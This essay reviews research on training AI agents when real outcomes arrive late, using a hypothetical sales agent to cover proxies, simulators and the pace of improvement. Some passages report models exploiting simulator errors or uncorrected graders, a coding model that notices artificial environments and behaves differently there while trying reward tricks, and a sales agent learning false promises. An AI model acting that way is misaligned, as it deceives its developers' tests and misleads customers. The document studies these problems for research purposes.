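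Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the mathematics and coding score. In a separate test with simulated users, a smaller model adapted to one user's preferred style, and after 50 exchanges its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time.

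None of these tests measured a late outcome. In sales, the method would teach the agent to write messages that customers do not object to, whether or not those messages lead them to buy. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through their replies.

Waiting a little longer can give a better signal. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent that learns from the code a programmer ends up with. When the model suggests code, the system saves the text before and after the place where the suggestion would go. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system collects the code that is now in that place. Another language model trims this code to the length of a suggestion, and the completion model trains to produce it. The share of suggestions that programmers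 accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Acceptance is still an early signal, but the code used for training at least reflects the programmer's own edits.

### Correcting a grader with a few expert judgements

Some work takes an expert to judge, and experts cannot read every attempt. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) let a weaker model grade most attempts and used a small number of expert judgements to correct it. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model provided the expert judgements, so the results do not show how well the method works with human ones.

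With an uncorrected grader, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, while the grader's scores kept rising. The peak gain in the expert's scores was 8% of the gain from training directly on expert scores for the stories, and 39% for the research plans. Ye and Benton found the decline hard to reverse once it had gone too far.

Their remedy is to train against the grader for a while, collect the expert's written comments on the model's latest attempts, use them to correct the grader, and continue. On stories, rewriting the grader's instructions recovered up to 35% of the possible gain with about 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, but corrections after the first barely helped. Retraining the grader's weights worked better, recovering about 80% of the gain on stories with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of the gain on research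 plans with 10 times fewer. The expert's written reasons were essential, because a grader trained only on the expert's scores misled the model again within 200 steps of every correction.

### Hints during a task and a score at the end

An agent can also use early signals to choose its next step and the final score to judge how good those signals were. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations as it works, for example to stop it from overthinking. At each turn of a coding task, the algorithm chooses among K steering settings. Before choosing, it gets a hint for each setting, a prediction of the setting's reward based on the model's internal state. When the task ends, it receives only the total reward, R.

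The algorithm then calculates how wrong the hints for its chosen settings were:

Z = R − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

L is the number of turns and m₁ to m_L are the hints. If the algorithm used several settings during a task, it has no way to trace the error to one of them, so it corrects its estimates only after tasks in which it used the same setting throughout. It gives those tasks extra weight to make up for the others, and it chooses settings so that such tasks are reasonably common.

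The main term in the algorithm's regret grows with √(K × V), where V is the sum of the hints' squared errors, with longer tasks weighted more. Accurate hints therefore reduce the regret caused by waiting for the score, while with bad hints the algorithm performs about as well as it would without them.

Luan and colleagues tested the method with a 27-billion-weight Qwen model. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 65% of problems, compared with 55% without steering and 62% with either the best fixed setting or an algorithm that learned only from final scores. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 34.8%, compared with 32.6% for the best fixed setting, a difference of two tasks. Steering clearly helps, but the advantage of combining hints with final scores could be due to chance. The theory also assumes that a task's reward is the sum of separate rewards for each turn. That is doubtful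 for a task like a sale, which one bad message can ruin.

### Refitting the proxy when outcomes arrive

A company can train on early signals every week and still use the late outcomes to correct them. It stores each deal's early signals and predicted result, compares the predictions with the actual sales once the sales are known, and refits the index.

Suppose the sales agent starts training on meetings in January, counting each as 20% of a sale, and 60% of the first quarter's customers agree to one. The predicted win rate is 12%, but on 1 April the company finds that only 10.5% bought. With 50,000 deals, the standard error is about 0.14 points, so the gap is not due to chance. The company can now reduce the value of a meeting to 17.5% of a sale and train on the new figure from that day. It can update the model every week, but the 90-day latency limits how often it can correct the proxy.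 If deals opened every day instead of all at once, the company could also refit the proxy every day, but each correction would still reflect how customers responded to the agent 90 days earlier.

Refitting from ordinary records may repeat the errors caused by confounding, so Sigerson and colleagues recommend randomised experiments that run until the late outcome is known. Even a few can show whether a proxy works. To build an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many experiments as the index has signals, and they must resemble the changes it wants to judge. Few platforms have enough, but the sales company could treat 100 groups of agents with different instructions as 100 small experiments in one quarter. Some groups will happen to get keener customers and therefore have more meetings and more sales, which makes meetings look more valuable than they are. The company can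 remove this bias by randomly splitting each group's deals in half and comparing the meetings in one half with the sales in the other.

People can also correct a proxy without waiting for a formal experiment. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to find bugs in new code. The early reward treated missed bugs and false alarms as equally bad, and the developers' colleagues who tried the model complained that it kept flagging harmless code. The developers changed the reward to count false alarms more heavily. They also measured how long people waited before switching to something else, and used this to penalise slow answers. With the corrected reward, the model caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 on problems like those in its training data, but it remained well behind on bugs from the company's own code, which was a new kind of code for the model.

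The company must also limit how far the model moves between corrections. An agent updated as often as Composer would change hundreds of times before the first sales came in. Ye and Benton's models began to get worse within a few hundred steps of training against an uncorrected grader. The numbers are not directly comparable because steps differ in size, but a quarter may well be too long to optimise against one fixed proxy. The company could make fewer or smaller updates, or add checks between the early signals and the sale, such as contract requests. An experienced salesperson could read 100 conversations from each new version and notice a false promise within a day or two. The company would still need the sales in April to check the salesperson's judgement.

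## Avoiding the wait with simulation, replay and historical records

The sales company has to wait until April to judge its January deals, but it already knows how last year's deals ended. If the agent could train on those deals, or practise on simulated customers, it would have outcomes to learn from on its first day.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

An old record can serve as practice if the model sees only what came before the outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this idea to train a language model to forecast news events. Their software froze a collection of news articles at some past date and wrote a yes-or-no question about what would happen over the following days or weeks. The model read only articles from before that date and gave a probability p. A separate model with access to later news had already looked up the answer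 y, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward was

y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a model scores best if its probabilities match how often the events happen.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025, and tested it on questions from February 2025 onwards. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between p and y, so lower is better. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

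| Model | 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 500 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B before training, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Before training, the model did barely better than answering 50% every time. Afterwards, it beat the larger model on both sets. Training involved no waiting for events because their outcomes were already known. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generates this kind of training data, so independent replication would help. They trained only on a fixed set of past events and did not test a model that keeps learning as new events are decided.

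A single outcome is a noisy guide to the right forecast. If an event with a 30% chance happens, the attempt that gave it the highest probability earns the most reward. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), training on outcomes therefore pushes a model towards extreme forecasts, while training on the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on such events, makes it hard to do better than the market.

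Yes-or-no questions add to the noise, since a model with bad reasoning still gets half of them right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They generated 744,963 questions from 248,321 news articles and kept 52,183 of them.

### Information from after the forecast date

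Chandak and colleagues discarded so many questions partly because later information can leak into the training data. More than 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks contained their own answer. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it got worse at forecasting, probably because it learned shortcuts instead of how to reason about the event. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved the model, and training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied improved it more.

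News archives can also leak information about later events. Publishers update old articles, and a search engine's ranking may reflect later events even if the user sets a date limit. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly copies of news sites and showed the model only articles from at least a month before each event was due to be decided. Some leaks are hard to stop because newspapers report certain events late, including scientific breakthroughs, so an article from before the supposed date may already hint at the result.

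The answer may also have been in the model's training data. Qwen3's developers have not published the date at which its training data end, so Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after April 2025, when the weights were released. On 302 such questions, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times larger. Turtel and colleagues began their test in February 2025, so Qwen3's training data could in principle cover some of the events. This probably explains little of their result, because the same model did hardly better than chance before they trained it.

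A sales database is likely to have the same problem. Suppose it has a field for the customer's contract manager, which staff fill in only after a signature. In old records, that field would almost perfectly predict which deals were signed. A model trained on those records to judge deals as they stood on day 30 would rely on the field and be useless on live deals, where it is always empty.

### Why old outcomes can score forecasts but not new actions

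Forecasting works well with old records because the forecast doesn't change the event, so researchers can score any number of forecasts against the same recorded outcome. Turtel and colleagues had their model make four forecasts for each question and scored all four against the same answer.

The sales company can do this with its finished deals by hiding everything after day 30, training a model to predict whether the customer will sign, and repeating the process for day 10 and day 60. This gives it a value function before any of January's customers have decided. But 50,000 old deals provide only 50,000 independent outcomes, no matter how many forecasts the company makes from each.

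An old deal shows only how the customer responded to the messages the agent actually sent. Reweighting helps if the old agent sometimes sent messages like those the new agent would send. Otherwise the company has to rely on the forecasting model to predict how the customer would have responded, and it has no old outcomes to check the prediction against.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If the agent stops replying to customers with a low predicted chance of signing, those customers won't sign. The next year's records will then seem to confirm the predictions, even for customers who would have signed with a little more attention.

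### Restarting from a saved state

Replay can supply the missing outcomes. Shah's software reran an agent from a chosen step to find the cause of a failure. A developer can compare two actions in the same way, by restarting from the same saved state many times with each action.

Suppose a coding agent has to choose between two designs halfway through a task. The developer restarts it from that point 20 times with each design, and the finished program passes its tests 16 times with one and 8 times with the other. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. All 40 attempts can run in parallel, so the comparison takes about as long as half a task. Confounding is impossible because everything before the choice was identical. To train a buyer, Bansal and colleagues restarted old runs of their simulated wholesaler in a similar way.

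The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, and the agent may not have seen all of it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the environment without producing any informative output. A developer who restored only what the agent had seen might bring the deleted file back.

Even software can be difficult to reset. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tried ordinary RL on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. If an agent deletes an item, it stays deleted for the next attempt, so the researchers had to restart the servers by hand after every pass through the tasks. Despite a lot of engineering, they could run only four sessions at once.

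A company can't restore a customer to an earlier state. Someone who has read a clumsy message on day 30 will remember it, and by the time the company tries a better one, the customer's budget and other offers may have changed. Sending the better message to a similar customer is an ordinary experiment, and the result still takes 90 days.

Replay also doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome that depends on the world outside the saved environment. A developer can restore a project as it stood in January and immediately test a new change to it, but whether a colleague would have reverted that change in July depends on six months of use. If that January is long past, the developer can partly answer this by also running tests that people wrote later in the year, after they had found more of the faults.

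### Environments that a language model generates

A learned simulator doesn't need to restore the environment, because it predicts how the environment would respond. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* writes the prediction as

ô ~ p( · | d, h, a )

where ô is the predicted observation, d is a description of the environment, h is the history of the interaction so far, and a is the agent's action. A language model can generate such predictions for thousands of attempts at once.

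Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind, DreamGym. They collected recorded attempts at tasks and had a strong language model explain why each action led to the next state. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce both the explanation and the next state. When an agent practises in DreamGym, the simulator looks up similar recorded steps, reasons about what the agent's action would do, and describes the result. At the end of each attempt, it gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. DreamGym also writes new variations of the tasks at which the agent succeeds about half the time, because the agent learns most from those tasks.

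The table gives success rates for an agent based on the same Llama model and trained with GRPO. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks.

| Training | Real steps during RL | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

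Chen and colleagues repeated this with other models and another RL algorithm, for a total of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. Training only in the simulator gave a lower success rate than real training in 10 of the 12, usually by a few points. When they added 5,000 real steps to the simulator training, its success rate was higher than that of real training in 9 of the 12. The evidence therefore favours using simulation to prepare for real experience more than to replace it. On WebArena, simulator training had the higher success rate in every comparison, but real training there had only four sessions, and the best DreamGym agent still failed 85% of the tasks.

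The zero in the table excludes the data used to train the simulator. For WebShop, Chen and colleagues used 3,600 recorded attempts, or around 36,000 real steps at their estimate of about ten steps per attempt. A company entering a new market would have no such recordings. The "real" environments are also benchmarks, so these results measure transfer from one artificial environment to another. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the approach to a single model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including search engines, phones and software projects. The paper reports that agents trained in deliberately difficult simulated situations did better than agents trained only in real environments.

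Chen and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much an agent improves in reality after improving in a simulator:

real improvement ≥ simulated improvement − update penalty − 2 × [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ × R_max × ε_P / (1 − γ)² ]

The update penalty grows with the size of the change to the policy. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in any reward, and ε_P is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is again the discount on later rewards, so 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Chen and colleagues conclude that a simulator needs accurate rewards and plausible consequences, but not a faithful copy of every web page.

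The formula's guarantee is weaker for long tasks, because the error term for wrongly predicted consequences grows with the square of the number of steps. If R_max is 1 and ε_P is 1%, this second error term subtracts up to 3.6 from a possible total reward of 10 for a task of about ten steps. For a task of about 100 steps, it subtracts up to 396 from a possible 100, so the formula guarantees nothing. Real results may be much better than this worst case, but the proof gives little support for simulating a 90-day sale one message at a time.

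A training algorithm also tends to find a simulator's errors. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that some developers limit how far a robot's policy can change while it trains in a learned simulator, to keep it from exploiting inaccuracies. Coding agents can also exploit flaws in a simulated environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that Composer's training environments have to imitate a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is artificial. It then behaves differently than it does with real users and tries tricks that earn a higher reward there.

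### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

AI research agents have a milder version of the sales agent's problem, because each experiment they propose takes real machine time. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to build machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. Instead of running every program, they had a language model read it and predict its score. They describe the prediction as

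predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Noise in the predicted scores averages out over many programs, but Yang and colleagues prove that bias limits the agent's final performance however long training lasts. They therefore also ran the programs for about 10% of the groups of attempts. They used the real scores to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into true ones, and updated the curve throughout training. When the predictions were unreliable, they gave more weight to the real scores.

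The table shows the average leaderboard percentiles of an agent with 9 billion weights on two sets of competitions it had not trained on.

| Source of scores during training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and real runs, uncorrected | | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Predictions and real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

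The corrected mixture did slightly better than real runs and used less than a third of the computation. Adding real scores to the predicted ones without correcting the predictions achieved much less, so most of the benefit came from the correction.

Yang and colleagues point out that the method only works when someone could predict the outcome by reading the agent's work. If the result depends on chance events that the program doesn't reveal, the predictions stay unreliable and training falls back on the real runs. A sale is closer to this case than a data-science program is, and its real results would take 90 days to arrive.

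The curve also always rises or stays level, so it can shrink the gap between two predicted scores but never reverse their order. If simulated customers believed a false promise of a discount and signed, while real ones left, no such curve could rank an honest opening above the false promise. Only the results of real deals would count against the false promise.

### Simulated users

Jackson and colleagues found with Composer that people are harder to simulate than computers. Two studies have measured how far simulated users differ from real ones. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop, normally played by a language model.

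In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users made the agent's job easier by giving all the relevant details at once and seldom complaining when it made a mistake. Of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. On an index of overall similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

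More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also gave one simulator instructions based on their findings. Some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The benchmark's automatic scoring also often disagreed with people's judgments. It checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent trained on τ-bench would therefore learn from inaccurate rewards even if the simulated users behaved exactly like people.

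*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be either higher or lower than with real people, so developers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. The researchers sorted shop tasks by how often the agent succeeded in simulation, then had people try a sample. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of those where its simulated success rate was 60%. The difference between the two groups of tasks was 60 points in simulation but only about 8 with people. Part of this may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks on only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on the next try.

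The simulated users also predicted the agent's results less accurately for some groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the predictions were worse for the second group. The agent's success rate also depended on the simulator, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% when one version of Claude replaced another as the customer.

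All the participants in both studies followed a script about an imaginary order. None was deciding whether to spend their own money, so neither study shows how well a simulated user predicts a purchase.

### Preferences that nobody has revealed yet

Better simulators might not solve this last problem. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay about the pace of AI progress, Reed (2026) argues that some practice data can come only from dealing with a real market, an idea he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his view, people reveal what they want through what they do, so information about how they will respond to a product doesn't exist until they encounter it. No amount of intelligence or data collection could put that information into a simulator beforehand. Reed calls the argument speculative and compares it to his experience with a twelve-hour board game. He plans for weeks,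 but his plans prove useless a few minutes after the other players start to act.

Models trained on past events forecast election outcomes much better than chance, even though those outcomes depend on choices that voters have not yet made. People's future choices resemble their past ones closely enough to be partly predictable, so Reed's argument is too broad if taken literally. It is stronger when the agent does something new, because there is then no record of how anyone responded to anything like it.

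A simulator that mispredicts the market can still be useful if it ranks the agent's options correctly. If simulated customers are too polite and sign 15 percentage points too often whatever the agent says, the ranking of its messages is still correct. Only errors that differ between messages can change the ranking. Suppose these errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of two percentage points in the win rate. The simulator will then correctly order two messages about 96% of the time if their true win rates differ by five points, but only about 64% of the time if they differ by one point.

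So a simulator can be good at rejecting bad options but poor at choosing among good ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people try a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds. The sales company could test 1,000 opening messages on simulated customers in December and try the best 20 on real customers in January, using each in 2,500 deals. In April it would know each message's win rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and could correct the simulator before choosing the next 20.

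Such a company would learn more from each quarter than one that tested 20 random messages, but it would still have to wait for the quarter to end. It would also miss any message that real customers would have liked but simulated customers did not. Reed's argument matters most for these messages, and the company can find them only by sending real customers some messages that the simulator ranked low.

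## How many improvement cycles fit in a year

With 90 days of waiting and a week of retraining and checks, the sales company has a cycle time of 97 days. It can therefore deploy about 3.8 improved versions a year, while Cursor's five-hour loop allows 1,752. To double performance in a year with n cycles, each cycle has to raise it by

2^(1/n) − 1

| Cycle time | Cycles a year | Gain per cycle needed to double in a year |
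|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,752 | 0.04% |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.19% |
| 1 week | 52 | 1.3% |
| 90 days | about 4 | 19% |
| 1 year | 1 | 100% |

For the sales agent, gains of 19% would mean win rates of 11.9%, 14.1%, 16.8% and 20%. That is a large gain to achieve in each round, but each round also provides 50,000 finished deals to learn from, and the company could confirm every step with a randomised test. In a fast loop, the company couldn't test each step this way. A gain of 0.04% would raise the win rate from 10% to 10.004%, and by the usual sample-size formula the company would need about 900 million deals per group to detect it. It could only measure the combined effect of many releases.

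### What would have to double

A win rate of 10% can double only three times, because a fourth doubling would take it past 100%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a measure without this ceiling, the lowest cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard of quality, with resource prices held constant. Performance doubles when this cost halves. For the sales company, the measure could be the cost of winning a certain kind of contract.

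Another candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has no ceiling either, but it is imprecise. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 19% gain would add 55 minutes, far too little to detect with an interval that wide.

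Whether a model has improved can also depend on how its work is scored. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes training a model to use software tools, which raised its score on the MCP-Atlas benchmark from 48 to 56. The benchmark breaks each task into several claims and counts the task as passed if the model covers at least three quarters of them. With further training, the model covered more claims but did not pass more tasks. Its developers don't know whether an even longer run would have helped.

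Even with a good measure, nobody can assume that every cycle brings the same gain. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate in simulated RL follows an S-shaped curve:

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_C is the pass rate after using an amount C of computing, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made half the possible gain at C_mid, two thirds at twice that amount and four fifths at four times, so each further doubling of computing adds less.

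Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted two curves to the first half of their longest run. A power law predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, while an S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, and the actual rate levelled off near 65%. Someone who extrapolates a deployed agent's early gains could overestimate its eventual performance in the same way. A new model or a new kind of work can start a new curve with a higher ceiling, but the company can't know in advance how high that ceiling will be.

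### The pace of simulated RL

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the earlier AlphaGo version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The sales fleet, at 200,000 deals a year, would need more than 24 years to complete 4.9 million deals. Simulated RL can also take months, however. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained for ten months.

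More recent examples come from language models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero made 10,400 updates in its 198-hour run, about one every 69 seconds. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues, using their ScaleRL recipe, made 7,400 updates in 100,000 processor-hours. If it used 80 processors, the size they give for a single run, it took about 52 days.

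Small runs can bring measurable gains within hours. *Libtt* (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using four processors. After 90 updates, which took about three hours, its accuracy on new problems had risen from 58% to an average of 73.3% over three runs. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained small coding agents to keep useful notes in files, and 200 updates took about a day. When one of these runs was repeated five times, the final scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a difference of a point or two between single runs could easily be chance.

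Longer tasks make updates slower. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) measured a run on real software tasks in which the median attempt was 29,000 tokens and some reached the limit of 131,072. The trainer's part of each step alone took about 17 minutes. The paper reports that training was numerically stable over the observed steps, but does not claim that the model got better at the tasks.

| Run | Updates | Duration | Time per update | Measured change |
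|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 198 hours | 69 seconds | AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 7,400 | About 52 days on 80 processors | 10 minutes | Pass rate levelled off near 65% |
| Small mathematics model | 90 | About 3 hours | 2 minutes | Accuracy from 58% to 73.3% |
| Coding agent with notes, 4 billion weights | 200 | 19.6 hours | 6 minutes | 8.2 points above a rival method, averaged over five runs |

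The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes what may be the largest run of this kind with published figures. Over four weeks, 10,500 processors generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks such as coding, mathematics and web search. The sales fleet would need 500 years to reach 100 million deals. Reflection reports that the model was still improving with more computing, with no sign of a plateau.

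### Updates and deployment cycles are different units

R1-Zero's 10,400 updates in eight days should not be compared directly with the sales agent's four deployment cycles a year, because each deployment cycle includes a round of retraining that may contain thousands of updates. The entire R1-Zero run would fit into the retraining stage of one deployment cycle.

Even within simulated RL, developers count improvement cycles in different ways. *QUEST* (2026), which trained agents to do online research, reports 80 training steps, but each step split its data into four parts and updated the model on each, for a total of 320 updates. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 updates from them, so it collected fresh data only about 650 times, or once every 18 minutes.

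Those 650 rounds are the better comparison with deployment, because in each one the model produced new attempts and learned from their results. If every round had taken 90 days, the run would have lasted 160 years. DeepSeek would have organised such a run differently, with far more data and more updates per round, but some updates would still have had to happen in sequence.

The fairest comparison would be measured improvement per day on the same task, but the published results cover different tasks. R1-Zero's accuracy on competition mathematics problems, which have known answers, rose fivefold in eight days. Cursor's A/B test found a 2.28% rise in the share of Composer's edits that users kept. At 0.04% per five-hour release cycle, that gain would take about 57 releases, or 12 days. But percentage gains in accuracy and in edits kept aren't comparable, and neither result shows how quickly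 an agent could learn to win more sales.

The run times also leave out a lot of work before and after training. Before an eight-day run starts, people have to build the environments, collect the tasks and try out the training method at a smaller scale. The finished model then needs the same checks as any other before release. Simulated RL turns attempts into updates much faster than deployment learning does, but its advantage is smaller when measured from one released model to the next.

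### Results every day from work begun 90 days earlier

The example so far assumes that the sales company opens all its deals on the same day. A real company would open them continuously, at about 556 a day for a fleet of this size. From the 90th day, about 556 results come in daily, so the company can retrain the agent every day if its checks are quick enough.

More frequent releases shorten the delay before a lesson is used. Suppose a deal takes 90 days to close, the company releases a version every 90 days, and retraining takes no time. A deal that opens just after one release closes just after the next, so its lesson is not used until the release after that, 180 days after the deal opened. For a deal that opens just before a release, the delay is only 90 days. The average is 135 days, and daily releases cut it to about 91. If an early signal reveals a bad version, daily releases also let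 the company replace it after it has opened 556 deals instead of 50,000.

Overlapping deals don't shorten a chain of discoveries in which each one depends on the last. Suppose the company learns on day 90 that customers who receive a security report early are more likely to sign. The agent starts sending the report to everyone, and by day 180 the company learns that many customers' lawyers object to one clause in it. The company rewrites the clause and finds out around day 270 whether this helped. Retraining the agent every day would bring each of these dates forward by a few days at most.

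The 90 versions released between day 91 and day 180 all learn from deals that opened before any results were known, so they make up one serial round, although each has more data than the one before. On the first day of results, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and it takes another 90 days to collect the 50,000 results that bring it down to 0.13 points.

The agent can test lessons about the end of a sale sooner. If it learns how to handle a last-minute request for a discount, it can use this in deals that opened weeks ago and see the results within days. The company could therefore complete dozens of improvement cycles a year for the end of a sale but only four for the beginning.

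### Growth with a fixed delay

The table of cycles treats improvement like compound interest, with each gain building on the last. Philosophers and AI researchers have studied the same mathematics for a different loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes the generation time T, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, from the doubling time:

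D = T / log₂(A_new / A_old)

A_old and A_new are the ability before and after one trip around the loop. If each trip takes 90 days and raises ability by 19%, the doubling time is about 360 days. With a 100% gain per trip, the doubling time would be 90 days, and with larger gains it would be shorter than the loop.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential even when the loop has a fixed length, if the gains keep getting larger. But ability can go to infinity by a fixed date, as some mathematical models of AI progress imply it will, only if the loop shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each loop takes at least 90 days, at most about four fit in a year, and each adds a finite amount of ability.

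Ord also describes a continuous version, in which the speed of improvement today depends on the ability of the system T days ago. This resembles a company that retrains daily on deals that opened 90 days earlier. If the speed of improvement is simply proportional to that earlier ability, the effect of a 90-day delay is as follows:

| Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a 90-day delay |
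|---|---|
| 365 days | 423 days |
| 30 days | 72 days |
| 7 days | 37 days |

Slow feedback therefore affects a slow learner very little. It matters most for an agent that would otherwise improve quickly, because the results it learns from were produced by a much weaker, earlier version of itself.

### The delay-limited rate in Burtsev's model

Burtsev models a small additional gain in an AI system's research ability and asks whether later progress makes it grow or fade. The gain helps the system do better research, which leads to further gains after a delay. But research also gets harder as it advances. The growth rate λ of the small gain satisfies

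λ + vσ = v × g × e^(−λτ)

Here v is the current speed of progress, σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, g is how strongly a gain in ability raises later research productivity, and τ is the delay before that happens. The strength of the feedback loop is R = g/σ. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Dividing the equation by vσ gives

λ / (vσ) + 1 = R × e^(−λτ)

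When research is very fast, vσ is large and the first term almost disappears. This leaves e^(λτ) = R, so

λ = ln R / τ

A small gain is multiplied by R once per delay τ, so it doubles in τ × ln 2 / ln R. With R = 1.5, the doubling time is about 1.7τ, or 154 days for a delay of 90 days. For the same delay, it would be about 655 days with R = 1.1 and 90 days with R = 2.

These are the fastest possible rates for each R. If vσ were only 1 per 90 days, the doubling time for R = 1.5 would be about 293 days. A laboratory could bring that closer to 154 days by doing more research at once, but only a shorter delay or a stronger loop would reduce it further.

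*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and shows why a strong loop is hard to achieve. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If a 10% gain in AI ability speeds up research on algorithms by 5%, and a 10% gain in algorithms raises ability by 8%, the links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, and the loop has a strength of only 0.4.

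Nobody has measured R. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year and chooses the other values to illustrate different possibilities. In these scenarios, raising the gain from AI research from 0.5 to 15 brings an illustrative threshold for artificial general intelligence forward from 21 years to 4.5, so the result depends heavily on a number that is still unknown. In the model, rapid progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, because more researchers and more computing can raise v and speed up progress without changing R. In Burtsev's main version, research gets so much harder near the limit of current methods that R eventually falls below 1 again.

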